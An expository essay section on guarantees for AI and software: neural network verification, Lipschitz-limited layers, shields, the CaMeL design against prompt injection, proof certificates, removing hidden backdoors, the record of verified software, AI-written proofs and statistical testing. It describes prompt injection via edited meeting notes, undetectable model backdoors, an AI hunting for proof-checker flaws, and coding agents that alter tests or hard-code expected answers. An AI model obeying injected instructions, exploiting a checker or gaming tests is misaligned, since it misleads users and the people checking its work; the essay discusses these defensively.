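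Better methods keep part of the dependency by enclosing each unit between two straight lines. For *z* between −1 and 1,

*z*/2 ≤ max(0, *z*) ≤ (*z* + 1)/2.

If we use the upper line for one unit and the lower line for the other, the difference is at most (*z* + 1)/2 − *z*/2 = 1/2. The bound is now −1/2 to 1/2, which is half as wide as before but still not exact. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If *z* is negative, both units output 0, and if it is positive, both output *z*. The difference is 0 in both cases, which completes the proof.

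Splitting is exact but can be very slow. Thirty units that could each be on or off have more than a billion (2^30) combinations, although a good verifier can discard most of them in large groups.

This much computation is probably unavoidable in the worst case, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues proved this in 2017 by turning logic puzzles into networks. Consider the clause "*x* or *y* or not *z*", where each variable is 0 for false or 1 for true. The unit max(0, *z* − *x* − *y*) outputs 1 if the clause is broken and 0 if it holds. A network with one such unit per clause can count the broken clauses by adding these outputs. Further units can detect and reject fractional inputs such as 0.5. The puzzle then has a solution exactly when the count can reach zero.

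The worst case has not stopped verifiers from improving. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a contest held in July. Each problem combined a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, encloses units between lines and splits cases, much as in the example. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The problems included these:

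| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice is appropriate throughout a range of positions and speeds |
| Safety certificates for simulated machines | 1,000–4,000 | From every state the network marks as safe, the machine stays safe |
| Sentence classifier for chatbot safety | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same label |
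| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 of its range |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same under small changes, in some problems to a single pixel |

Checking the collision networks has become much faster. Some of the original checks took days and others never finished, while the 2026 contest allowed just under two minutes for each.

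The 94% success rate applies to problems that the organisers and tool builders chose to be neither trivial nor hopeless, so it doesn't show how much of what matters about an ordinary network a developer could verify. Network size is a poor guide to a problem's difficulty, since a proof about one pixel of an image covers very little. The vision transformers had only two or three layers and labelled about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Their designers had replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. None of the problems involved a large language model writing text.

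The properties are also limited. Most concern small changes to a particular input, and none resembles "never misleads the user". The sentence classifier comes closest, because one version must recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. But another model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof starts from those numbers. A new way of asking the question might produce numbers outside the region the proof covers.

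Verifiers also contain bugs, so they belong to the trusted base. The organisers recorded 94 answers from one tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. They want tools eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check. This matters more now that AI writes verifiers too. Anthropic's Claude Code did most of the work on the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months, while two researchers directed it. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

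Developers can make verification easier by training a network so that the bounds stay tight. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten categories. One classifier labelled 83.5% of the test pictures correctly. Its certified accuracy was 66.0%, meaning that for this share of the test pictures, α,β-CROWN also proved that the label stays correct if every pixel value changes by up to 2/255 of its range.

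A wider version of the network did better on ordinary pictures, at 85.4%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3%. It may not have been less robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the pictures for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one. If all the unfinished cases were safe, robust accuracy would be about 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the narrower one. A certificate covers only what has been proved, so a better part can get a lower rating if it is harder to analyse.

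### Layers with a built-in limit

Another approach avoids the search for a proof by setting a limit, before training begins, on what each layer can do. A layer stretches distances by at most *L* if any two inputs a distance *d* apart produce outputs no more than *L* × *d* apart. Mathematicians call *L* a Lipschitz constant. The limits of successive layers multiply, so if every layer stretches distances by at most 1, the whole network does too, whatever weights it learns and however many layers it has. This is the same kind of induction as for the averaging kit.

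The limit turns a network's score into a certificate. Suppose that a network scores a picture 0.9 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", a margin of 0.5. If someone alters the picture by a distance *r*, the list of scores moves by at most *r*. The alteration closes the margin fastest if it lowers "cat" and raises "dog" equally, by *r*/√2 each, which reduces the margin by √2 × *r*. The label therefore can't change as long as

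*r* < 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35.

The calculation takes one division, and nobody has to search through cases.

Without a strict limit on how much each layer can stretch distances, the guarantee quickly becomes too weak to be useful. Twenty layers that each stretch distances by up to 1.5 allow a total stretch of 1.5^20, or about 3,300. The same margin then certifies a radius of only about 0.0001, far less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. The true stretch may be much smaller, because the direction one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. Multiplying the limits doesn't account for this, just as the simple ranges didn't account for the link between two identical neurons.

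Designers can enforce a limit of 1 by dividing a layer's weights by its greatest stretch. But if a layer doubles distances in one direction and halves them in another, dividing by 2 makes it preserve distances in the first direction and shrink those in the second to a quarter. After several layers, the network may barely respond to differences in the second direction. Many designs therefore use layers that behave like rotations, which preserve every distance. Even so, a network that can't stretch distances can't give very different scores to two similar pictures, so it struggles to tell a cat from a dog when they look alike.

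*LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to networks with billions of parameters, and lists results for earlier designs. The table compares some of these results with those of the networks from the competition. "Each value" means every number in the picture may change by up to the given amount. "Total distance" limits the combined change, as in the calculation above. The two limits are not interchangeable. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 2/255 moves it a total distance of about 0.43, slightly more than 108/255.

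| Pictures | Certified change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Each value, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | Proof after training |
| CIFAR-10 | Each value, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | Proof after training |
| CIFAR-10 | Total distance, 36/255 | 73.3% | 64.8% | Limited layers |
| CIFAR-10 | Total distance, 108/255 | 73.3% | 47.1% | Limited layers |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | Total distance, 36/255 | 47.8% | 36.7% | Limited layers |
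| Tiny ImageNet (200 categories) | Total distance, 36/255 | 41.2% | 29.0% | Limited layers |

*LipNeXt* beats the earlier designs on every measure except CIFAR-10 at a total distance of 108/255, where an older design certifies 49.0% of the pictures. So without extra training data, none of these networks certified even half the pictures at that distance. The best unrestricted networks label more than 99% of CIFAR-10 correctly.

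Some of the loss comes from making a model robust, and some from making its robustness provable. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such designs, puts the best tested robustness on CIFAR-10 at 74%, the share of pictures on which a strong set of attacks failed when allowed to change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The certified figure in the table for changes of that size is 35.5%. A stronger attack might lower the tested figure, but the certified figure is proven to hold against every attack within that limit.

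More training data improves certified accuracy, but with diminishing returns. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, doubling the training set adds about 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the data again.

Developers can choose how much accuracy to give up for stronger robustness certificates. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses layers with limited sensitivity to input changes in networks that label every pixel of an image. A single training setting controls the balance between accuracy and certificate strength.

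This is the closest thing to a learned part with a rated limit. The limit holds for every input and any weights that training finds, and it still holds when designers stack the parts. But it covers only sensitivity to small changes in the input, so a network that confidently labels every cat a dog can have excellent certificates, and one that gives the same answer to everything has perfect ones. The property also suits pictures better than language, where adding the word "not" can reverse what a sentence means.

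### Shields that limit what a learner can try

When the property that matters is about a system's actions, developers can prove something about the structure around the network without establishing the properties of the network itself. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced one version of this approach in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). A shield resembles the guard on the reservoir, but it also works during training, so the system never has to cause an accident to learn to avoid one.

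To build a shield, engineers start with a model of the environment and a list of states to avoid. A program removes those states, then removes any state from which the system might be unable to avoid a removed one, and repeats this second step until it finds no more. The learner may choose any action that keeps it within the remaining states.

Suppose that each second a warehouse robot can change its speed by at most 1, and then moves a number of squares equal to its new speed. It is moving at speed 2, five squares from a wall. Speeding up to 3 would leave it two squares from the wall, too close to stop. It could slow only to 2 in the next second, which would take it right up to the wall, and then to 1, which would make it crash. The shield therefore blocks speed 3 and lets the robot choose 1 or 2.

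If the model is right, the robot never crashes, however badly it has learned. Nothing guarantees that the model is right, or that the robot will deliver any packages. How much usefulness the robot loses depends mainly on how cautious the model's assumptions have to be. If people can only step out ten or more squares ahead, the robot can travel at speed 5, because it stops within 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 squares. If they might step out three squares ahead, its top speed is 3, which is 40% slower.

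Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, identifies the main weakness of shields and similar methods. They either need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need complete knowledge of how the surroundings behave, or don't scale to large problems. Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot that finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its learned model predicts that the route is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes that agents keep track of where their models are reliable and treat the shortcut as uncertified until they learn more. This would be a sensible precaution, but it requires a learned system to detect where its own model is unreliable.

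### CaMeL and instructions hidden in data

AI agents that read email and web pages face a different danger, called prompt injection. An attacker hides an instruction in a document, and the model follows it as if the user had written it. Training makes this less common but doesn't rule it out. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, presents a system called CaMeL that is designed to prevent the damage, though the model remains just as easy to fool.

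Suppose that a user asks an agent to send a sales report to the address in some meeting notes, and that an attacker has edited the notes. CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts an address and sends the report there.
2. A reading model sees the notes and extracts the address. It can't use any tools, so an instruction hidden in the notes has nothing to act on.
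3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before sending the report, it checks these records against a security policy.

The attacker can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never receives the notes. The attacker can still make the reading model return the wrong address. The interpreter records that this address came from notes outsiders can edit, so a policy can block the message or require the user's approval.

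If the interpreter works correctly and the policies are right, this guarantee covers which actions the agent takes and where data goes, but not whether what the models write is true. If the user only wants a summary of the notes, an attacker can make the summary false without breaking any policy. Information may also leak indirectly, for instance through how long the program runs. Users who have to approve too many actions may start approving them without reading them.

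CaMeL's guarantee caused a fairly small drop in task completion. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks such as handling email, banking and travel bookings, CaMeL completed 77% with its guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also used nearly three times as much text from the models. A company whose agents handle private data might well accept these drawbacks in exchange for protection that doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker is.

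### Certificates for the steps around a language model

CaMeL controls where data may go. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) attaches proofs to other steps around a language model, such as comparing an answer with its sources or checking an action before it happens. The language Lean checks the proofs. The model remains unverified and only makes proposals.

Each proposed action has a condition that must be true beforehand and another that must be true afterwards. Koomullil tested this on an agent that managed files in a sandbox, and injected unsafe actions among its proposals. The checked system blocked 67% of them, short of Koomullil's target of 95%, whereas a list of forbidden commands blocked 28%. The checked system didn't block any legitimate deletions.

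A third of the unsafe actions got through despite valid proofs, because the written conditions didn't rule them out. The log showed which conditions needed extending, which is more helpful than an unexplained failure. Still, critics of formal verification expect this kind of gap in the written conditions.

Another certificate checks for contradictions. In one of Koomullil's examples, a medical system recommends a drug and reports that 95% of its claims have support. But the official label it has just retrieved contradicts its claim that the patient's kidneys work well enough for the drug. A score that counts only support does not show this, so the certificate also counts evidence against each claim and blocks the answer if there is too much.

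In a test with questions about several documents at once, this method caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of good answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block at least 26.6% of good answers to catch them all. Koomullil revised the hypotheses over several versions of this test before a run confirmed them all, so the result needs to be repeated on new data.

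A certificate proves less than its name could suggest. A learned model decides whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim, and Lean confirms only that the rest of the calculation follows from those decisions. If the model misreads the drug label, the certificate will still be valid, but the answer may be dangerous. Koomullil acknowledges this and lists five such judgements that the proofs assume are correct. The certificates also can't catch a falsehood that the model repeats consistently and that corrupted sources support.

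Shields, CaMeL and these certificates, like the payment filter, work best when software can detect a bad result from a simple fact, such as a distance, an address or a deleted file. When detecting one takes judgement, they have to rely on another unrated model.

### Removing a fault without finding it

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a network can hide a fault that no efficient inspection will find. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), which Goldwasser co-wrote, shows that a user can sometimes remove such a fault without detecting it.

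For example, suppose the correct answer for a row of switches is 1 if an odd number of certain switches are on, and 0 otherwise. The user doesn't know which switches count. An untrusted model gives the correct answer for 99% of all possible settings of the row, but its maker has arranged for it to be wrong on one setting, *x*, which the user needs.

The user chooses a random setting *r*, then makes a second setting by starting from *x* and flipping every switch that is on in *r*. The user asks the model about *r* and the second setting instead of *x*, and adds the two answers, counting 1 + 1 as 0. If both answers are correct, the sum is the correct answer for *x*.

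For example, suppose that only the first and third of three switches count. If *x* is on-off-on, the correct answer is 0, because both switches that count are on. Let *r* be on-on-off, so that flipping the first two switches of *x* gives off-on-on. The correct answer is 1 for both *r* and off-on-on, and 1 + 1 counts as 0, which matches the correct answer for *x*.

Each question on its own is completely random, so the model's maker can't arrange for it to hit the fault. Each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the sum is wrong at most 2% of the time. If the user repeats this 15 times with new random settings and takes the majority answer, the chance of error is below one in a billion. This takes 30 questions instead of one.

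Construction makes the system reliable here, which inspection can't do. The user never looks at the model's weights or learns whether it had a fault. The repaired system is reliable because of how the user combines the answers, and the same procedure would remove any other fault affecting up to 1% of settings.

This is possible because the correct answers follow a known pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results when the correct answers are close to those given by a linear or polynomial formula, or by certain other functions with a simple mathematical structure. Nobody knows a pattern like this for recognising cats or giving honest advice. If a user added random values to every pixel of a cat picture, the result would be noise, and the model's answer for it would not help the user tell whether the original showed a cat.

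## What the record of proved software shows

Few trained networks have been proved to have useful properties, but some ordinary programs have had machine-checked proofs for about twenty years. Other people have since tested, attacked and built on these programs, and the resulting record is the best available evidence of how systems built with proofs go wrong. Most programmers never tried the method because, until recently, proving a program could cost far more than writing it.

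### A kernel and a compiler

seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. A fault in the kernel can undermine every program that runs on it. In 2009 its developers proved that its C code does what a formal specification states, and *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites the result as "a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations". seL4 has only 8,700 lines of C. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for every line of code.

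The seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let an ordinary program read memory reserved for the kernel. seL4's developers had to add a workaround for the affected Intel chips, although nothing was wrong with the C code.

CompCert is a C compiler. A faulty compiler can turn a correct program into an incorrect one, so a proof about C code is worth little without a reliable compiler. Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved that CompCert's translation preserves what a program does. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, the proof language formerly called Coq.

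In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. They compiled randomly generated C programs with several compilers and compared the results, because if the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. They reported more than 325 new bugs across the compilers. Every ordinary compiler they tested had faults in its optimiser, the part that rearranges code to make it faster. They found none in CompCert's verified optimiser. Its wrong translations came from the front end, an early stage that had no proof. After CompCert's developers fixed these, the team found no more wrong translations in about six years of processor time.

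Yang and colleagues did find a different kind of fault in CompCert. The compiler sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits the processor allowed. The formal description of the processor had left out this limit, so the proof was about a machine slightly different from the real one. The next tool in the chain happened to reject the bad instructions.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

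A distributed system runs on several computers and is supposed to keep working when one of them fails or a message arrives late. Such systems are hard to test because their behavior depends so much on the order of events. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three that had machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) and found 16 bugs.

Eleven of the bugs were in the code that connected the verified programs to the network and the disk. The proofs assumed, for instance, that this code correctly turned messages into bytes and back. Three more bugs were in the specifications. None was in the protocols, the rules the computers use to coordinate, which are usually the hardest part to get right.

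The other two were in the verification tools. These undermined the guarantee itself, because a faulty tool can report success for a program that doesn't meet its specification.

Some of the 16 bugs were serious enough to crash servers or give users wrong results. Knowing what a proof leaves out helps testers decide where to look. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests aimed at the boundary between verified and unverified code, and these could find 13 of the 16 automatically.

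### A flaw underneath a verified compressor

In the most recent case, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of their main theorems is that compressing any data shorter than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte) and then decompressing the result gives back exactly the original. A program that copied its input without compressing it would satisfy that theorem too, so the project also has proofs about the details of the compression format.

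*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of random or deliberately malformed inputs. A Claude agent received the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it wouldn't know about the proofs and give up early. Sixteen fuzzers made 105,823,818 attempts over about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but led to the discovery of two faults elsewhere.

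One was in the ZIP archive reader, which had no proofs. An archive records the length of its contents, and lean-zip used that number without checking it. A 156-byte file with a recorded length of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses while it runs. When a program requests *n* bytes of memory, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If *n* is 2^64 − 1, the largest number the runtime can store, adding 24 wraps the total round to 23, just as a two-digit counter at 99 shows 23 after 24 more steps. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program may copy in far more data, overwriting adjacent memory. Attackers often use such overflows to take control of a machine.

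This fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to then, and every program that used the faulty function. If several safeguards on an AI system ran on the same runtime, an attacker who found such a flaw might disable them all at once, even if each had a proof.

### How to read the pattern

| System | What the proofs cover | Where people found faults |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The C code does what the specification states | The processor |
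| CompCert | Translation preserves what a program does | The unproved front end; the description of the processor |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | The protocols and the code that carries them out | Connecting code (11), specifications (3), verification tools (2) |
| lean-zip | Compression and decompression | The unproved archive reader; the Lean runtime |

To some extent, this pattern was inevitable, because if everything in a proof's trusted base is correct, the theorem holds and any fault must lie outside what it covers. The record also gives an idea of how much trouble remains there, which varies between systems. The optimiser was a major source of errors in all the other compilers, so proving it correct removed a large share of the danger. In the distributed systems, the proofs dealt with the subtlest errors but left many ordinary ones that could still lose a customer's data.

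The record also comes from a small group of projects. Experts wrote most of this software with unusual care and kept it small so that they could prove things about it. It would probably have had fewer bugs than average even without the proofs. CompCert is the most convincing case because the same developers wrote its verified and unverified parts, and both went through the same tests.

Some of the faults were in the front end and the archive reader, which had no proofs. Developers can close such gaps by proving more. Other faults came from an incomplete description of a processor. These are harder to deal with because the proof still succeeds, without revealing the omission. People found them by running the real system.

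### How the price of a proof fell

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary programming, since a proof checker catches a language model's mistakes. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* had reported that Claude Code could complete many difficult proof steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project.

*lf-lean*, from the start-up Theorem, shows how much AI can reduce the need for experts. Theorem had AI models translate all 1,276 statements in a programming textbook from Rocq into Lean, with a proof that each translation was equivalent to the original. The models completed 1,237 of them, or 97%, without help. The other 39 included six very hard statements that blocked the rest. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the remaining 33.

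Theorem estimates that the proofs would have taken 2.5 person-years by hand, which would make the work about 350 times faster. Nobody did it by hand to check, but the estimate is reasonable. Theorem found a median of about 2,558 verified lines per person-year in past projects, and at that rate the textbook's 6,000 lines would take a little over two person-years. The 15 hours don't include building the software that produced the specifications.

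The models succeeded by building on parts that were already proved. More than 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, some on as many as 61. When a model translated a statement together with everything it depended on, its chance of success fell by about two thirds for each additional dependency, and it never succeeded with more than nine. Theorem instead gave the model the earlier translations, already proved, and asked only for the next one. The proof checker checked that the pieces fitted together. This worked because every piece had a precise statement that the next could build on, which few parts of an AI agent have.

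Benchmarks for writing new verified code show similar progress. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave models 423 specifications in Lean and asked for a program and a proof for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of them when it could work as an agent, search Lean's mathematical library and make up to 50 attempts. Yao concludes that the field needs harder benchmarks, drawn from modern code. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.4, so the benchmark now reveals little about what AI can't do.

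### Turning 239 tests into theorems

The largest project so far concerns software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries, produced in a collaboration with Theorem. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests important open-source code by fuzzing. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes a string of bytes to part of a library, and the fuzzer looks for strings that cause a crash.

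Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into theorems. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, each theorem states that the compiled test program will exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so no amount of fuzzing could establish this. Claude proved the theorems for 239 test programs, and Rocq's small checker confirmed the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

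OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the length of the proofs as about 180 million lines of Rocq. The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

| Project | Length of proof | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 200,000 lines | 20 person-years |
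| CompCert | 42,000 lines | 3 person-years |
| lf-lean | 215,000 lines | About 15 hours |
| The 123 libraries | About 180 million lines | A few weeks for a team |

These projects proved very different things, so the table can't give an exact rate of progress. It also leaves out computing costs. But the difference is so large that human labour is no longer a good reason to leave a small, clearly specified program unproved.

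The work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude wrote patches for the bugs it found. Where a proof needed a patch, the theorem applies only to the patched version.

The theorems have other limits. They cover only the functions that the existing tests call, and a library may have many more. They assume one thread of execution, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. They also apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few personal computers use. They do not cover the same library compiled for an ordinary PC, although fixing a bug in the source code fixes it in both versions.

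Most importantly, not crashing is a modest requirement. Anthropic went further in a few cases, such as having Claude prove that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the format's published standard.

Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of how CPython, Python's standard implementation, behaves. The proof can't show that the description is right, so the team ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs on both the interpreter and CPython. The results matched 99.95% of the time, and the remaining 850 or so mismatches were known oddities. This is a sensible way to check a specification when a working example of the right behaviour already exists.

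### Proofs about the code that actually runs

Anthropic and Theorem proved properties of the compiled program instead of its source code, so they didn't have to trust a compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives another reason to work this way. Programmers use many languages, each with complicated rules, but all their programs end up as instructions for a few types of processor, so one accurate description of a processor type can be used for programs written in any language. Leip reports a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, which is the type of processor in most PCs and servers and is much harder to describe than RISC-V.

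Google DeepMind has since applied the approach to Signal, the messaging app Tegmark proposed as a first target for verified code. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of Signal's unmodified library, as compiled for ARM processors. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a user's keys today can't use them to read yesterday's messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof.

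The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. There are 250 lines of proof for every trusted line, which is a very good ratio, but 26,000 lines is still three times the length of seL4's entire C code. A mistake in those lines could make a theorem mean less than it seems to. DeepMind had an agent write the specifications under human guidance and left only the proofs to autonomous agents.

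Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks that proofs about compiled programs solve only a small part of the problem, because people still have to trust the descriptions of the processor and of Linux. Keles compares a proof with a bug report, which anyone can confirm by running the program on the input that triggers the bug. A claim that no input causes trouble depends on definitions and models that are much harder to check, and one mistake in them can invalidate the whole claim.

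The proof checker also needs scrutiny, especially when an untrusted AI writes the proofs. Kleppmann expects it to be virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a small, verified checker. That is fair for accidental errors, but an AI that searches hard for any accepted proof might find a flaw in the checker. Keles notes that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind. A second, independently written checker would help, because the AI would then need a false proof that exploits a flaw in each checker.

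### Who checks the specification

The biggest AI successes also had specifications that already existed, or nearly did. The requirement not to crash is much the same for every library. A translation has to match its original, so Theorem could generate all 1,276 specifications automatically. Cryptographers had spent years defining the security properties that DeepMind proved about Signal.

Even "the same as the original" was hard to define. Programmers usually count two types of data as equivalent if each can be converted into the other and back without losing anything. Applying this definition to logical statements makes any two true statements equivalent. Theorem points out that the trivial statement "True" would then be an acceptable translation of "my C++ compiler is correct", if the compiler is correct. Theorem therefore had to require the statements to match in structure as well. Its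 grading program also rejects proofs that add unsupported assumptions, because a proof that assumes its own conclusion is worthless.

A proof checker can't detect that a theorem is weaker than intended. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes checking the mathematics behind a system called VEIL. The work took one to two times as long as writing the research paper and uncovered a real bug. But a mistake in the trusted base weakened one of the theorems. Claude had proved the stronger version along the way, even though the weaker one would have been easier to prove. Succinct found most such issues only after building a tool to help people review the work.

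Other models may be less conscientious. Yao notes that coding agents sometimes change the tests or write code that produces only the answers the tests expect. An agent that writes its own specification could similarly choose one that is easy to meet. If the agents in Vaid's experiments had been free to rewrite the task, they could probably have made it easy enough to complete without cheating. Developers who let AI draft a specification therefore need someone else to review it, preferably someone who tries to think of a bad program that would meet it.

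Formalising code can be useful even without such a review. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 describe one of Anthropic's software kits in formal language, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus agree that the bugs were real, but point out that finding them doesn't show the remaining code is correct. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying expertise still matters, but Succinct's experience supports them.

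Keles adds that the effort of writing proofs used to offer some protection against meaningless ones. Researchers who spent years on a kernel or a compiler had no reason to prove something trivial, and other experts studied the result closely. Now anyone can produce millions of lines of valid proof that establish almost nothing. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to state which properties they have proved and what they have assumed.

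### What carries over to AI systems

Several safeguards for AI depend on ordinary programs with clear specifications, such as the filter that caps payments, the sandbox around a coding agent, and the interpreter that runs CaMeL's plans and tracks where each piece of data came from. Proving these programs correct used to be expensive. The Python interpreter that Claude wrote is not far from what CaMeL needs, although its developers would also have to specify the data tracking and prove it correct. An attacker would study these programs first, so proving them correct is worth the effort. ARIA now funds this kind of work.

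Such safeguards are also likely to have faults where the older systems had them, in the code that connects a verified part to everything else. For example, a payment filter may add up totals correctly but treat two spellings of a recipient's name as two people. The proof would still hold, but the recipient could receive twice the daily cap.

The record is much less informative about an AI system that acts in the physical world or among people. The main difference, which *Research Priorities* identified in 2016, is that ordinary software is correct or incorrect relative to a machine whose behaviour is fixed and known, while a robot works in surroundings that its designer knows only partly. CompCert's developers left one limit out of their description of a processor even though the manufacturer had published a manual for it, and no such manual exists for a hospital or an electricity market.

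## How much testing can establish without proof

Almost everyone now judges AI systems by testing them. Testing requires no world model or access to the weights, and undecidability doesn't prevent it, because a tester only records what happened in particular runs. The tester then needs statistics to estimate how much those runs reveal about all the others.

### Three divided by the number of tests

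Suppose that a system fails each test with the same unknown probability *p*, and that the tests are independent. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A tester who has seen no failures wants to know how large *p* could plausibly be. The usual convention is to reject any value that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

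*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the system fails at most 1% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The tester doesn't need to understand how the system works. But the number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so establishing a limit of one failure in a million with the same confidence takes three million clean tests.

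For a system that runs continuously, engineers count hours of operation instead of tests. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would need 340 years. If one of them fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers then fix the fault, they have a new program and, strictly speaking, must start counting again.

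### Software that has to work for a billion hours

Some safety-critical systems have targets like this. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that requirements for a failure probability below 10^−9 per hour prompted their earlier work on the subject. Two papers from 1993 argued that testing could not show that software met such a requirement.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli looked for ways to avoid the enormous number of tests. One was to use a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the increasing time between failures as programmers fix faults. They concluded that these models still require far too much testing.

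Another candidate was redundancy. Suppose two teams write separate programs for the same job, and each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both programs fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours, and testing each one takes a manageable 300,000 hours. But both programs may fail on the same difficult inputs. If one in a thousand of the first program's failures coincides with a failure of the second, both fail together once in 100 million hours, a hundred times as often. Testing for such coincidences takes as long as testing a single program for the original target, because the coincidences are just as rare.

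Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem through degrees of belief. Suppose that someone starts out treating all failure rates as equally plausible, then sees *t* hours without a failure. The chance of a further *s* hours without one is

*t*/(*t* + *s*).

A year without failure justifies even odds on another year without failure. After 10,000 hours without failure, the chance of a further billion is about one in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that engineers might sometimes build software this reliable, but argued that the engineers would usually be unable to show that they had.

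*IEC 61508*, an international standard for safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level. But as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, the standard also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Adding other evidence to the tests

Engineers usually have some evidence about a system before they test it, such as a careful design, a good record with similar products, or a proof. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results, but the answer may depend heavily on details of the prior belief that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian methods instead require only a few modest judgements and assume the worst about everything else.

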